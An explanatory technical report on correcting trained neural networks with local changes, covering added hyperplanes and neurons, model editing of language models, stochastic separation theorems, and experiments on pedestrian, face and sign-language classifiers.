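# Correcting Trained Neural Networks with Local Changes: Added Hyperplanes, Added Neurons and Model Edits

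## What is a local correction to a trained network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. The weights stay fixed after training, so any mistakes the network has learned remain. A local correction is a change to a trained network meant to alter its output only on chosen inputs. Research on local corrections goes by several names ("correctors", "neural network repair", "model editing") and covers image classifiers, networks that control vehicles and aircraft, and language models.

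Suppose a pedestrian detector keeps reporting a certain lamp post as a person. Its owner bought it from a supplier and has neither the training images nor the budget to retrain it, but does have the video, the false alarm, and access to the numbers the detector computes on its way to an answer. In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) studied a detector with this kind of fault. They trained VGG-11, a standard image-recognition network, on 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 pictures without any. It classified every training picture correctly, but on 435 frames of street video from Nottingham it raised 189 false alarms alongside 2,896 correct detections. More training on the same pictures would not have helped, because accuracy on held-out images had already begun to fall. The researchers instead left VGG-11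 unchanged and added one unit after it, which cancels a detection when the numbers VGG-11 computed for it resemble those of a known false alarm.

### The case against retraining

The obvious alternative is to add the lamp post to the training set and retrain the network from scratch. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, concede that this gives the better result but object that it is very expensive for a model with billions of weights. Users also keep encountering the error until the new network is ready. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that the training data may be unavailable, either because a third party built the network or because the examples are private. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, note that nothing guarantees the retrained network will outperform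 the old one, and it may well make mistakes that the old one did not.

Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining from scratch. It continues training from the existing weights for a few steps, using only the example the network got wrong or a small set of examples. In most networks every prediction depends on all the weights, so a step that changes one answer changes others too. When this severely damages what the network had learned, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of single edits on an image classifier with an error rate of 6.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made 1,000 separate edits, each forcing one test image to take a randomly chosen label. With plain gradient descent, the usual training method, an edit changed the error rate over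 the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points on average. A variant that scales the step for each weight separately reduced this to 1.77 points, while Adam, another popular variant, raised it to 19.4. Most of the random labels were wrong, so these edits were probably harsher than genuine corrections would be. Even so, 3.8 points is a large change for an edit to one image, given the original error rate of 6.3%.

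The other extreme is a lookup table, which is checked before the network runs and stores the right answer for each input the network got wrong. The table leaves the network's other answers unchanged and needs almost no resources. But as Sinitsin and colleagues observe, it fails when the camera captures the same object from another viewpoint or a user rephrases the question. Local correction is the search for a method between a lookup table and retraining the network.

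### Feature vectors, hyperplanes and ReLU units

A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into another list. The list that represents the input at an inner layer is called a feature vector. In the pedestrian study, the researchers took this vector from the second-to-last fully connected layer of VGG-11, where it has 4,096 entries. One can think of it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, with the lamp post at one point and each real pedestrian at another.

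To tell the lamp post from the pedestrians, the added unit needs a boundary in that space. The simplest is a hyperplane, the flat surface that is a line in two dimensions and an ordinary plane in three. A perceptron is a unit that marks one side of it. It multiplies each entry of the feature vector **x** by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and fires if the total is positive:

l(**x**) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0.

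The weights set the direction the hyperplane faces and *b* sets its position. The name "perceptron" goes back to Frank Rosenblatt, whose original machine also had a layer of random threshold units in front. Gorban and Tyukin mildly object that later authors kept the name but dropped the layer. In the pedestrian study, when the perceptron gives a positive l(**x**), the program turns the detection's score negative and the detection disappears.

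Modern networks mostly use units with a graded response. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes the same weighted sum *z* and outputs max(*z*, 0). Its output is zero on one side of its hyperplane and grows in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane on the other. The zero output is useful for corrections because an added ReLU unit does not change the network's answer for any feature vector on its inactive side.

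### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

The same geometry turns up inside language models. These are almost all transformers, which alternate attention layers, where information passes between words, with feed-forward layers, which process the vector at each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the output of a feed-forward layer, leaving out constants, as

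FF(**x**) = ReLU(**x**·**k**₁) **v**₁ + ReLU(**x**·**k**₂) **v**₂ + … + ReLU(**x**·**k**ₘ) **v**ₘ.

Each **k** is a key, a list of weights that the layer compares with the incoming vector. A good match gives a large coefficient, and the layer then adds that much of the corresponding value **v** to its output. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already noted in 2017 that the layer could be read this way. Geva and colleagues went further by examining what the keys match. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 texts that activated each one most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes" or texts about television shows. In the top layer, one value favoured the word "line", and 84% of the fifty texts that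 best matched its key continued with that word ("one ship of the…").

Most pairs fit the theory less well than that last example. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that actually followed its key's most strongly activating text for only about 3.5% of pairs, though this is far above chance. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word is not the top-ranked word of any of its individual values. So a fact is not stored in a single pair that someone could replace. Newer models use a more complicated formula, replacing ReLU with SwiGLU, which passes one weighted sum through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applied the key-value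 reading to such models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found the pairs about as easy to interpret as the features that purpose-built analysis tools extract.

The formula is a sum, so one can correct a model by adding a term to it. The new term has a key that matches only the problematic input and a value that pushes the output towards the right answer, and every existing term stays in place.

### Reliability, generality and locality

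Whether a correction has worked depends on three properties. In what follows, *f* is the original network, *f′* is the corrected one, *x* is the input that *f* got wrong, and *y* is the output wanted for *x*.

- Reliability: *f′(x) = y*. The corrected network gives the wanted output on the input it was corrected for.
- Generality: *f′(x′) = y* for every input *x′* that should be treated like *x*, such as a rephrasing of the same question or another view of the same lamp post.
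- Locality: *f′(u) = f(u)* for every unrelated input *u*. Outputs elsewhere stay as they were.

In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues asked for reliability, locality and speed, but did not list generality. Huang and colleagues list reliability, locality and generality, but define locality as giving the *right* answer on unrelated inputs rather than the *old* one. Under their definition, a correction that accidentally repairs another error is a success, whereas it breaches locality if the old answer must be kept. This report uses the stricter definition, which requires the old answer, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) likewise scores editors by whether they preserve the original output.

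Neither definition specifies which inputs belong with *x* and which are unrelated. If the boundary around the lamp post is tight, the detector may raise the same false alarm at dusk or when it views the post from across the road. If the owner loosens the boundary to cover those views, it may also include thin, upright people in similar light. The detector would then miss a pedestrian, which is worse than the original false alarm.

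Language models show the same conflict. SERAC, an editor described in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), stores corrections outside the model and uses a classifier to estimate whether any of them applies to a new question. If one does, a second model answers using the stored correction; otherwise, the original model answers. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) tested SERAC on questions that its corrections should not affect. SERAC left the answer unchanged for 89.3% of questions about a neighbouring subject, but for only 33.1% of questions about a different fact concerning the same subject. The classifier had probably learned to rely on the subject's name, which helps it recognise rephrasings of a corrected question but also makes it select other questions about that subject. Extra training on such questions raised the 33.1% to 63.4%, so the conflict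 depends partly on how accurately the classifier judges which questions a correction covers.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) compares generality to recall and locality to precision, which search engines have to trade off against each other. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a model cannot have both perfect generality and perfect locality if it packs more features into its vectors than they have dimensions. The proof makes particular assumptions about how the features are packed, and it does not rule out a useful compromise. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that the poor generality in published results comes largely from how researchers make edits and is not a fixed limit.

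### Few weights are not few outputs

It is tempting to suppose that a small change to the weights must be a local one. A network small enough to check by hand shows otherwise. Fu and Li use one with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output should stay between 0 and 2:

y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

At the input (0.9, 0.9) the output is 2.6, which is too high. Changing the weight in front of x₂ from 2 to 4/3 lowers it to exactly 2, so the edit is reliable. Although it changes only one weight, the edit fails on both locality and generality. The output at (0.2, 0.8), which was correct, falls from 0.8 to about 0.27, and the output at (1, 1), right next to the error, is still too high at 2.33.

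The same happens in larger networks. When Sinitsin and colleagues confined their gradient-descent edits to the first of the classifier's four main blocks of layers, the average shift in test error rose from 3.8 points to 18.3. Early layers feed everything after them, so restricting the edit to fewer weights made it less local. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) report the most drastic case in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They set one of the roughly seven billion weights in the language model Mistral-7B to zero, and its score on a four-choice science quiz dropped from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the score expected from guessing. Such weights are rare, and in five other models zeroing the largest weights in the same kind of layer had almost no effect. They also trained a smaller model with an update that slightly changed every entry in its attention matrices,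 and its score on the quiz rose from about 61% to 67%. That gain was on the task they trained for, so it doesn't prove the change was local, but it shows that an update can change millions of weights without ruining the model. A correction is local when it changes the outputs for only a small set of inputs, and the number of edited weights is a poor guide to the size of that set.

### Where a correction can sit

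A correction can go in three places. The first is at the network's output. Gorban and his co-workers call the added part a corrector. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a classifier that recognises situations with a high risk of error, together with a new decision rule for those situations. The original system stays unchanged. The pedestrian unit is the simplest kind of corrector, a filter, which can delete a false detection but cannot add a pedestrian that the detector missed.

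A correction can also go inside the network, as an added unit with its own gate. This unit is the extra key and value from the feed-forward formula. Transformer-Patcher repairs language models this way, adding one neuron per mistake. Because the unit adds to the network's internal vector, it can produce a new answer as well as block an old one. However, the gate's accuracy depends on how well its hyperplane separates the inputs that need correcting from the rest. With smooth activation functions, the gate also never closes completely, and Huang and colleagues accept a remaining activation of about 0.004.

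The third option is to change existing weights. This adds no parts and needs no detector, so nothing switches the change off. If an edit adds a matrix D to a layer's weights, every input with feature vector **x** receives the extra term D**x**, whether or not it is related to the error. The edit is therefore local only if D**x** is close to zero for the inputs whose outputs should stay the same, and the editor has to arrange that in advance.

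In 2018, Gorban and colleagues described an ideal corrector. It should be simple and should not damage the existing system's skills where that system works well. It should learn quickly and without iteration, meaning that a single calculation from the stored feature vectors gives the weights. It should also allow new corrections without destroying earlier ones, because a system in use will keep making mistakes and its owner will want to add more correctors.

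A lookup table would meet all four requirements, because none of them is generality. In the 2016 pedestrian paper, the elements of a corrector also "should be able to generalize". A perceptron might do so, because its hyperplane cuts off a whole region around the error and not just a single point. But that region is unbounded, since the corrector applies to everything on the far side of the hyperplane. It is far from obvious that such a crude cut could include one lamp post and exclude more than a hundred thousand pedestrians. The case for correctors rests on theorems about high-dimensional space, according to which it usually can.

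## Why can one hyperplane separate a single mistake from everything else?

In a high-dimensional cloud of points, a hyperplane near the edge usually cuts off almost none of the points. A hyperplane can therefore separate one point from a very large number of others, which is what a corrector must do. Stochastic separation theorems each give a minimum probability that some hyperplane separates one randomly placed point from every point in a given sample.

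### Shells and caps

Suppose a network's feature vectors are spread evenly through an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. One of them, **x**, belongs to an input the network got wrong, and M others belong to inputs it got right. In 2016, Gorban and colleagues calculated the probability that a hyperplane separates **x** from all M of the others.

Their proof starts from the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is in its outer shell. Shrinking a ball to a fraction 1 − ε of its radius multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1/5, the inner ball keeps 51% of the volume in three dimensions but only 0.0014% in 50 dimensions. The chance that **x** lies in the shell outside the inner ball is therefore 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

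A hyperplane at right angles to the line from the centre to **x**, at a distance 1 − ε from the centre on the same side as **x**, cuts a cap off the ball. If **x** is in the shell, it lies inside this cap. By Pythagoras' theorem, the cap's flat base has radius ρ = √(1 − (1 − ε)²). The cap fits inside half a ball of that radius, so it has at most ρⁿ/2 of the original ball's volume. With ε = 1/5, ρ is 3/5, and the cap has at most 11% of the volume in three dimensions and at most four trillionths in 50.

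The hyperplane separates **x** from the sample if none of the other points falls in the cap. Each one misses it with probability at least 1 − ρⁿ/2, and the points are independent, so all M miss it with at least that probability to the power M. Multiplying by the chance that **x** is in the shell gives the theorem:

P ≥ (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)(1 − ρⁿ/2)ᴹ, where ρ = √(1 − (1 − ε)²).

The bound holds for any ε between 0 and 1, so one can choose the ε that makes it largest. For n = 50, ε = 1/5 and a billion other points, the first factor is 0.99999 and the second is 0.99597, so the probability of separation is at least about 0.996. The permitted number of other points grows exponentially with the dimension, by a factor of about 5/3 per extra dimension at ε = 1/5.

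The same argument guarantees almost nothing in low dimensions. Gorban and colleagues evaluated the bound for samples of 10,000 points in a ball, then simulated samples of the same size from a cube and from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In the simulations, they calculated the share of points separated from all the others by a hyperplane through the point, at right angles to the line from the centre to that point.

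| Dimension n | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball: guaranteed probability | 0.00004 | 0.036 | 0.41 | 0.946 | 0.998 |
| Cube: median share in simulations | 0.0004 | 0.011 | 0.27 | 0.947 | 0.999 |
| Normal: median share in simulations | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.770 | 0.982 |

In a square, only about four points in 10,000 passed. In 30 dimensions nearly all of them did, whatever the shape of the cloud.

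The theorem concerns one point, but nobody knows in advance which input a network will get wrong. In a stronger version, every point in the sample must be separable from all the others. In 50 dimensions, this holds for 1,000 points with probability above 0.985. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) uses a simpler proof, which adds up the chances of failure, to show that 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions are all separable with probability above 0.99.

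### Computing the hyperplane in one step

Mathematicians already knew that random points in high dimensions tend to be separable. Bárány and Füredi had proved a version for the ball in 1988, and Donoho and Tanner one for the normal distribution in 2009. The 2016 result added that a simple formula gives the hyperplane, so no training is necessary. Write ⟨**a**, **b**⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of two vectors, and ‖**a**‖ for the length of **a**. For data centred on zero, the added unit fires on a feature vector **z** when

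⟨**x**/‖**x**‖, **z**⟩ ≥ ‖**x**‖.

The error itself supplies the weights, and its distance from the centre supplies the threshold.

This hyperplane passes exactly through **x**, so a slightly different view of the same lamp post may fall on the wrong side. Replacing ‖**x**‖ on the right with α‖**x**‖, where α is below 1, moves the hyperplane towards the centre. For any stored point **y**, the positions of **x** that would make the unit fire on **y** form a ball whose diameter runs from the centre to **y**/α. This ball takes up at most a share (1/(2α))ⁿ of the volume. By adding up these shares, Gorban and colleagues found in 2018 that a random **x** is separable from a stored set with probability above 1 − θ if the set has fewer than θ(2α)ⁿ points.

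With n = 50 and a 99% guarantee, that formula allows about 160 million stored points at α = 0.8 but only 91 at α = 0.6. It gives no guarantee at α = 0.5 or below. So generality and locality conflict even in the idealised ball, although the threshold can be loosened further in higher dimensions.

Real clouds of feature vectors are usually stretched, with much more spread in some directions than in others. The remedy is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that takes the spread into account:

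**w** = Cov⁻¹(**x** − **m**).

Here **m** is the mean of the other points and Cov is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. The unit fires when ⟨**w**, **z**⟩ reaches a threshold at or just below ⟨**w**, **x**⟩.

In a two-dimensional example, a bell-shaped cloud has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, and an error lies 5 units from the mean along both. The error is ordinary along the long axis but extreme along the short one. If the weights point from the mean to the error, about 16% of the cloud lies beyond the hyperplane. Fisher's weights are 0.05 and 5, which give the long axis little influence, so fewer than one point in a million lies beyond it.

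Multiplying by Cov⁻¹ has the same effect as whitening, which rescales the cloud to have equal spread in every direction and so turns an ellipsoid into a ball. Whitening keeps hyperplanes flat and changes all volumes by the same factor, so the theorem for the ball also holds for the ellipsoid. Directions with almost no spread make Cov⁻¹ enormous or undefined, so the 2018 recipe subtracts the mean, discards those directions, whitens what is left and then applies the threshold. According to *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020), rough whitening is good enough as long as the remaining directions do not differ too much in spread.

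### Why two units do better than one

A single unit fails if even one other point falls in the cap. A second unit can exclude such points if the corrector acts only when both units fire.

Two units can always separate a single error from the rest of a finite sample. If we project the data onto a plane in which no other point coincides with the error, two lines meeting at a sharp enough angle will separate it from the other points. But the two units then have nearly opposite weights, and a small change to either can destroy the separation. Gorban and colleagues therefore required the two sets of weights to be uncorrelated, which puts the hyperplanes at right angles.

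Under that condition the second unit can still remove up to n − 1 stray points, unless they line up in some special way, so the pair is at risk only when n or more points fall in the cap. With 30 dimensions, ε = 1/5 and ten million other points, the cap contains at most about one stray on average, and the guarantee for a single unit drops to about 0.33. Thirty or more strays are very unlikely, so the guarantee for the pair stays at about 0.999.

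This gain applies to the stored sample. The second unit has enough adjustable weights to exclude any n − 1 strays, wherever they are, so excluding those points is no evidence that it will exclude the next one.

### Data that do not fill a ball

Gorban and colleagues wrote in 2018 that real data are far from independent draws from a single distribution, and they looked for weaker assumptions than an even spread of data through a ball. Their calculation with excluded balls already makes no assumption about the stored points, which may sit in clusters or along a line. Only the error **x** has to be random, and its distribution does not have to be uniform.

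The theorems require a distribution that has no heavy tails and does not pack a large probability into a tiny volume. If the density of **x** is at most C/rⁿ times the uniform density, for a constant C and some r between 1/(2α) and 1, the permitted number of stored points is θ(2rα)ⁿ/C. Grechuk and colleagues calculated this limit for α = 0.8, r = 0.75, C = 1 and a 99% guarantee. In 100 dimensions, the density can be up to three trillion times the uniform one, and **x** is still separable from any 828,180 points. In 50 dimensions the limit is 91 points, and in ten dimensions the theorem does not cover even one.

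Grechuk and colleagues also studied log-concave distributions, a broad family with a single hump and tails that fall off at least exponentially. For the whole family, the permitted sample size grows only like exp(b√n), where b is a constant, so doubling the exponent takes four times as many dimensions. They showed that this rate cannot be improved much for the whole family, but for a narrower group that includes the normal distribution, the sample size can again grow exponentially in n.

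### Intrinsic dimension

In all these formulas, n is the number of dimensions the data actually occupy. The pedestrian detector's feature vectors have 4,096 entries, but if they all lay along one line, the data would be one-dimensional and the theorems would not guarantee separation. Counting coordinates is therefore misleading, and one needs to measure how separable the points are.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning*, defined the dimension directly from separability. In the later notation of Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, the intrinsic dimension of a distribution D at threshold δ is

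n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨**x** − **y**, **y**⟩ ≥ δ),

where **x** and **y** are two independent draws from D. Set δ to zero first. The condition then reads ⟨**x**, **y**⟩ ≥ ⟨**y**, **y**⟩, which means that a one-step unit built for **y** would also fire on **x**. The probability P is therefore the chance that a unit built for one random point fires on another. The logarithm converts it into a dimension, and each extra unit of dimension halves the chance.

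The constant −1 makes the definition agree with ordinary dimension for points drawn uniformly from a ball. If **x** has length t, the points **y** whose units fire on **x** fill a ball of radius t/2, which takes up a fraction (t/2)ᵈ of the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball. Averaging over all **x** gives 1/2ᵈ⁺¹, so the intrinsic dimension is d. A data set in which one pair in 2,048 fails to separate has an intrinsic dimension of 10, however many coordinates its vectors have.

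The intrinsic dimension also depends on the threshold δ. When δ = 0 and the points lie on the surface of a sphere, no unit of this kind fires on a second point, so the intrinsic dimension is infinite. This is true even of a circle, where each hyperplane touches the curve at only one point. At the other extreme, the intrinsic dimension is −1 if the unit always fires on the second point. A negative δ moves the hyperplane inwards, so the intrinsic dimension then measures how separable the points are with some margin.

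Sutton and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension for language models in 2024, using 20,000 prompts taken from Wikipedia. In Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, it was typically much lower than the number of coordinates. It was low in the early layers and peaked about halfway through, so the choice of layer affects how selective a correction can be. The intrinsic dimension also gives a limit on how often an added neuron fires by mistake.

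### Clustered data

Similar images, such as images of buses, have similar feature vectors. These vectors form dense clusters, which violate the requirement that no tiny volume contains a large probability. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by separating whole clusters.

In the simplest model, each cluster lies inside a small ball of radius R. The proof is the same as before, except that the radius of the excluded balls grows from 1/(2α) to 1/(2α) + R(1 + 1/α), because the hyperplane must separate all the points of one cluster from all the points of the other. With α = 0.9, r = 0.9, C = 1 and R = 0.1, a random cluster is separable with 99% probability from 30 others in 50 dimensions and from about 93,000 others in 100 dimensions. These results don't depend on how many points each cluster contains.

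A cluster can also be long in some directions if it is narrow enough in most others, but knowing its orientation must still leave its position uncertain. If its longest axis points at the centre of the data and is long enough, no such hyperplane can separate the cluster even from the centre.

These theorems help when mistakes form their own cluster. They don't cover a mistake inside a cluster of correct cases, such as a lamp post whose feature vector is among those of thin pedestrians.

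### From stored cases to future inputs

Separating a mistake from every stored case does not by itself show what the unit will do on future inputs. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a hyperplane can split almost any 4,097 points into any two groups, so separating a sample of that size is no evidence about other inputs. A larger sample is more informative. If a unit fixed in advance does not fire on any of 100,000 correct cases, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about three in 100,000 similar ones. But Fisher's discriminant uses the stored cases to set the unit's weights, so a fair test needs cases that were not used to set them.

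High dimension also does not guarantee that a unit can recognise errors as a group. Sutton and colleagues showed this in 2023 with two classes of points, each filling a ball of radius 1. When the centres are far enough apart, the best hyperplane classifies almost every point correctly in high dimensions. Below a certain distance, which depends on the dimension, its accuracy drops sharply towards 50%, the same as guessing. If the balls do not overlap, a hyperplane can separate them even in one dimension.

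They therefore defined a relative intrinsic dimension, which uses the same formula with δ = 0 but draws **y** from one distribution and **x** from another. Applied to a corrector built from a single known error, with its hyperplane through that error, the theory gives two exact probabilities:

- The unit fires on a new error with probability 1/2ᵃ⁺¹, where *a* is the intrinsic dimension of the errors.
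- The unit fires on a correct case with probability 1/2ᵇ⁺¹, where *b* is the relative intrinsic dimension of the errors to the correct cases.

A useful corrector needs a small *a* and a large *b*, so the errors should resemble one another and differ from everything else. If errors and correct cases fill the same 50-dimensional ball, both probabilities are 1/2⁵¹. The unit would then disturb practically nothing, but it would also miss practically every other error. High dimensionality makes it easy to leave correct cases alone, but whether the unit also fixes other errors depends on how alike the errors are. A corrector is therefore more promising for a lamp post that keeps causing the same false alarm, since its views probably have similar feature vectors, than for a collection of unrelated mistakes.

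In 2021, Gorban and colleagues tested a corrector on errors that had not been used to build it. They trained a small network on nine of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and it classified 84% of the training images and 73% of the test images correctly. Their corrector reduced the feature vectors to 20 dimensions and used ten Fisher discriminants, one for each cluster of correctly classified images. On the test images, it caught about 70% of the errors and passed about 70% of the correct answers. Because most answers were correct, at those rates it wrongly flagged nearly 2,000 correct answers while catching roughly 1,700 errors. This was still better than the basic theorem would suggest, since in 20 dimensions the theorem guarantees separation from only 121 points. Gorban and colleagues suggest that the cluster structure explains the difference, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

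*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) proves a different kind of theorem, which addresses future inputs directly and assumes nothing about the shape or dimension of the data. The corrector reduces each feature vector to a single score, using a rule chosen without looking at a set of labelled cases, and then uses those cases to set a threshold. It rejects any answer whose score falls on the wrong side. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the proportions in the labelled set can be from the true ones, which gives minimum probabilities for rejecting a new error and for accepting a new correct answer.

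A strong guarantee requires many known errors. Suppose the threshold rejects 90% of the known errors of one class. With 1,000 known errors, the formula guarantees that the corrector rejects a new one with probability at least 0.84. With 100, the guaranteed probability is 0.73, and with only one, the situation for which one-step correctors were designed, it is about 0.05. The guarantee also requires the new input to come from the same distribution as the labelled cases, so it no longer holds if the owner sets the threshold on summer video and then runs the detector through the winter.

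## Do added hyperplanes filter out errors in real classifiers?

A single added unit can remove a few known errors from an image classifier with few or no side effects. The evidence that it also prevents new errors is weaker, because some experiments tested the unit on the same errors that researchers had used to build it.

### One unit on a pedestrian detector

The pedestrian detector from 2016 moves windows of several sizes across each video frame, resizes every crop to 128 × 128 pixels and passes it to VGG-11. Gorban and colleagues compared its detections with the pedestrians' true positions to identify false detections, then built filters from the 4,096-entry feature vectors.

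They began with the formula for a ball-shaped cloud, which takes the weights from the false detection itself. They picked 25 false detections at random, built a separate filter for each and ran it on the 114,000 pedestrian pictures from the training set. Every filter removed its own error, but on average it kept only 97.9% of the pedestrians, losing about 2,400 pictures. Such a loss would have been practically impossible if the feature vectors had filled a 4,096-dimensional ball, but they vary substantially in only 13 or 45 directions, depending on which of two standard tests is used.

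Fisher's discriminant, which accounts for the unequal spread, did much better. The researchers reduced the vectors to their first 50 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and again built 25 single-error filters. Each removed its error and kept all 114,000 pedestrians, and the result was the same with 2,000 components. The researchers had also used the pedestrian pictures to compute the covariance matrix, but a filter with 50 weights is unlikely to fit 114,000 points by accident.

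One filter for 25 errors at once is a harder problem. The weights now depend on the difference between the average false detection and the average true one, and the threshold has to be low enough to catch the least extreme of the 25. With 50 components, the filters could not separate the errors from the pedestrians perfectly. With more than 87, they removed all 25 errors and lost no pedestrians. Geometry explains why a group needs more dimensions. If 25 error vectors of length 1 are at right angles to one another, the hyperplane that passes through all of them is only a fifth of the way out from the centre, so it cuts off a much larger cap than a hyperplane for a single error. Extra dimensions shrink the cap again. (Gorban and colleagues write that these errors came from the training set, which is hard to square with their report that VGG-11 classified all of it correctly.)

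The street videos were a more realistic test. On the Nottingham video, a Fisher filter built on one false detection removed that error without losing a pedestrian, but filters built on more errors lost more and more true detections. A support vector machine, which searches iteratively for the hyperplane with the widest margin between two groups, removed 13 false detections without losing any true detections. Beyond that point, its losses grew more slowly than those of the Fisher filters.

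Results on two other videos were very different. On the INRIA video, which has 288 frames, a support vector machine cut the false detections from 31 to 0 and the true ones from 490 to 489. On the ETH video, which has 1,208 frames, it removed all nine false detections but also 118 of the 4,288 true ones. That is about 13 true detections lost for every false one removed, so the detector would have been better without the support vector machine on this video.

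The researchers trained a new filter for each video, using false detections from that video. The zeros therefore show that a hyperplane can separate known errors from pedestrians, as the separation theorems predict. They don't measure how well a filter removes new false alarms, so the experiment doesn't test generality. The pedestrian counts are more informative. For the Nottingham video, the support vector machine's examples of pedestrians came from the original training pictures. If the same is true of the other two videos, the losses of 1 in 490 and 118 in 4,288 were among pedestrians that weren't used to train the filters, and the experiment is a fair test of locality.

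The only evidence about new errors comes from the Nottingham video, where the Fisher filters removed considerably more false detections than the researchers had used to build them, and more than the support vector machine did. Gorban and colleagues therefore prefer Fisher's method for a few errors and the support vector machine for many. But the extra errors came from the same 435 frames, and neighbouring frames look much alike, so some may have been the same object a moment later. Removing these repeats would still help the owner of a fixed camera, but the result is weak evidence that the filters would work on another street.

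### Errors the filter had not seen

A stronger test came from a system that times airport security queues by detecting passengers' faces at the boarding-pass gates and again at the security gates. During a three-month trial at a large British airport, the cameras sometimes detected faces where there were none, which could have slowed the server. These errors depended on the camera and its position, so the developers could not remove them all in advance.

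Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2019), in *Blessing of dimensionality at the edge*, reproduced the problem with a public street video from Montreal and a Haar detector, an older and very fast method for finding faces. The researchers used a stronger detector, MTCNN, to label the detections, which gave 21,896 true ones and 9,372 false ones. They trained a corrector on half of each group and tested it on the other half.

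A single hyperplane removed about 90% of the false detections in the test half (roughly 4,200) and about 5% of the true ones (roughly 550), which raised the share of real faces among the detections from 70% to about 96%. It had no access to the detector's inner layers. Its input was the 12,288 colour values of each 64 × 64 crop, reduced to 200 principal components. Training took about three minutes on a laptop, and each decision took less than a millisecond on a small embedded processor.

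The single hyperplane only has to use a direction in which false detections differ from true ones on average, so it need not isolate every error here. In high dimensions, even a small average difference can be enough to separate most of the two groups. Suppose the groups fill n-dimensional balls of radius 1 whose centres are a distance d apart. A hyperplane midway between the centres puts at most a share (1 − d²/4)^(n/2) of each group on the wrong side. With n = 200 and d = 0.3, this bound is about 10%.

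However, too many dimensions can make the corrector overfit. When the researchers kept 6,000 principal components instead of 200, the corrector did well on the training half but worse on the test half. The training half contained only 4,686 false detections, fewer than the number of dimensions, so the corrector could fit their accidental features.

Both halves came from the same video, so this test shows that a filter can prevent further errors by a camera that has already made thousands of them, but not that the filter would work on a different camera. The labels contain any mistakes that MTCNN made, but they required no human work. An owner could use the same arrangement to keep correcting a detector that needs little compute with one that needs more.

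### Several hyperplanes and a dispatcher

A single hyperplane works poorly when the errors have little in common. The natural remedy is to sort the known errors into clusters and build a hyperplane for each. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, tried this on Inception, a standard image-recognition network that they had adapted to read the digits 0 to 9 in American Sign Language. On 10,000 further images, the network was 82.4% accurate, with 1,760 errors, of which 10 involved the sign for 0 and 410 the sign for 4. They built correctors from 80% of these images, including 1,408 errors, and tested them on the rest, which included the other 352 errors.

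They reduced the feature vectors to 174 principal components and found that most errors pointed in directions nearly perpendicular to one another, with only a few modest groups of similar ones. They then divided the errors into 76, 150, 224 or 298 clusters, averaging from about 19 errors per cluster down to about five. The corrector acted if any cluster's hyperplane fired. Another version added a second hyperplane perpendicular to each of these to screen out correct answers.

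On the images used to build the correctors, more clusters gave better results, and the paired hyperplanes lost almost no correct answers. On the test images, the improvement levelled off, and single hyperplanes did about as well as pairs. The second hyperplane in each pair had been fitted to exclude particular correct answers, which did not help much with new ones. Tyukin and colleagues interpret the result as overfitting and suggest that it happened partly because the errors did not resemble one another. They also describe cascades, in which the corrected system is corrected again, but they ran only one round, so they did not test whether later rounds would help.

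Letting any hyperplane trigger a correction also means that each added hyperplane may reject more correct answers. If 100 hyperplanes each fire on 0.1% of correct answers, together they may reject up to 10% of them. The 2019 method avoids this by finding the cluster of errors nearest to the new input and using only that cluster's hyperplane. In the face-detection test, Tyukin and colleagues found that 100 clusters performed noticeably better than one under this rule, though finding the nearest cluster took extra computation.

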